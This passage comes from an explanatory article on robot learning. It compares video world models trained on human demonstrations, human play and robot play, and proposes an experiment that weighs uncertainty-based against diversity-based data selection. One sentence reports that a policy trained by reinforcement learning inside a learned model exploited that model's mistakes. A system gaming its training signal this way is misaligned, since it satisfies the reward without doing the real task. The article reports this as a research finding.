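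The choice of objects probably also contributed to safety. The main experiments used a bowl, a toy polar bear, a carrot, blocks and a towel, which can survive a lot of clumsy handling. The evaluation measured predictions and task success, not damage, so it doesn't show whether the system would be safe among fragile objects.

### Equal hours of human and robot data

*PlayWorld* trained three video models on six hours of data each. One used human demonstrations of specific tasks, another used human play, in which an operator handled the objects freely, and the third used robot play. The models were tested on more than 500 clips from over 20 policies. The table shows the visual difference between predicted and real images on LPIPS, a standard scale where lower is better.

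| What happened in the clip | Human demonstrations | Human play | Robot play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| Object slid | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 |
| Object slipped | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| Object changed shape | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 |

The three models predicted successes about equally well. Training on robot play had a clearer advantage in predicting most failures, since demonstrations contain few of them. A model trained on demonstrations often showed the arm picking up an object it had actually missed. A safety filter using such a model could not detect the failure, which is a serious drawback of collecting only successful demonstrations.

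With 30 hours of robot play, the predictions improved further in every category except collisions, where the error rose from 0.074 to 0.076. More human data brought only small gains. But robot play also relied on human work, because π0.5 had to learn from demonstrations before it could collect any data.

Finally, the researchers used the video model to improve two policies, one for taking a carrot out of a bowl and one for folding a towel. Each had learned from at most ten demonstrations. After reinforcement learning inside the model trained on play, success on the real robot rose by up to 65%. Reinforcement learning inside a model trained on demonstrations helped less and sometimes lowered success, because the policy learned to exploit the model's mistakes. The same could happen with the play-trained model if training went on too long. The researchers tested only these two tasks and measured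 each success rate over 20 real trials.

### Is uncertainty or diversity the better guide?

These studies don't answer this question directly. *SAVE* and *RECALL* used uncertainty to choose human demonstrations for a policy, while *PlayWorld* used varied instructions to collect robot data for a video model. *PlayWorld* compared robot play with human data but not with robot data gathered under uncertainty.

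The closest existing test is the diversity baseline in SAVE's experiments. It converts the starting images into embeddings and repeatedly picks the scene farthest from those already picked. Compared with random choice, this raised success by about 4 points for X-VLA and 5 on Push-T, but made almost no difference for SmolVLA or FastWAM. SAVE beat the diversity baseline by 4 to 13 points in all four tests, and also beat it on the real arm. Visual variety alone therefore seems to be a weak guide to what training data a policy needs, since a red mug may look very different from a white one even if the arm can already lift both.

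However, varied images are not the same as varied behavior. *PlayWorld* could get a clean grasp, a slip and a collision from very similar starting scenes by changing the instruction, and the SAVE baseline cannot reward that kind of variety. More varied behavior does not always make a model better, either. The model trained on human play predicted failures better than the one trained on demonstrations, but it was the worst of the three at predicting how often real policies would succeed. The researchers suggest that people moved too differently from the policies.

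*PlayWorld* rejected uncertainty as a live reward from a model that keeps changing, but that objection doesn't apply to every use of uncertainty. SAVE scores its scenes between rounds of training, while the policies are fixed and the robot is still, so an engineer can inspect the chosen scenes before anyone acts on them.

A fair comparison could use this difference. Several groups of identical arms would start with the same policy, objects and safety limits. A vision-language model would propose a long list of instructions for each group. One group would choose from the list at random, another would choose the most varied instructions, and a third would choose those with the highest uncertainty under a model that stays fixed until the next day. A fourth could first discard near-duplicates, then choose by uncertainty. Each group would get the same robot hours and human help, and the researchers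 would count breakages and interventions.

They would then train the same kinds of policy and video model on each dataset several times, and test them on both old tasks and tasks that no group had practiced. They would need about 600 independent trials per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points between two methods with success rates near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. At two minutes per trial, each method would need 20 hours of robot time, not counting any repeats of the training.
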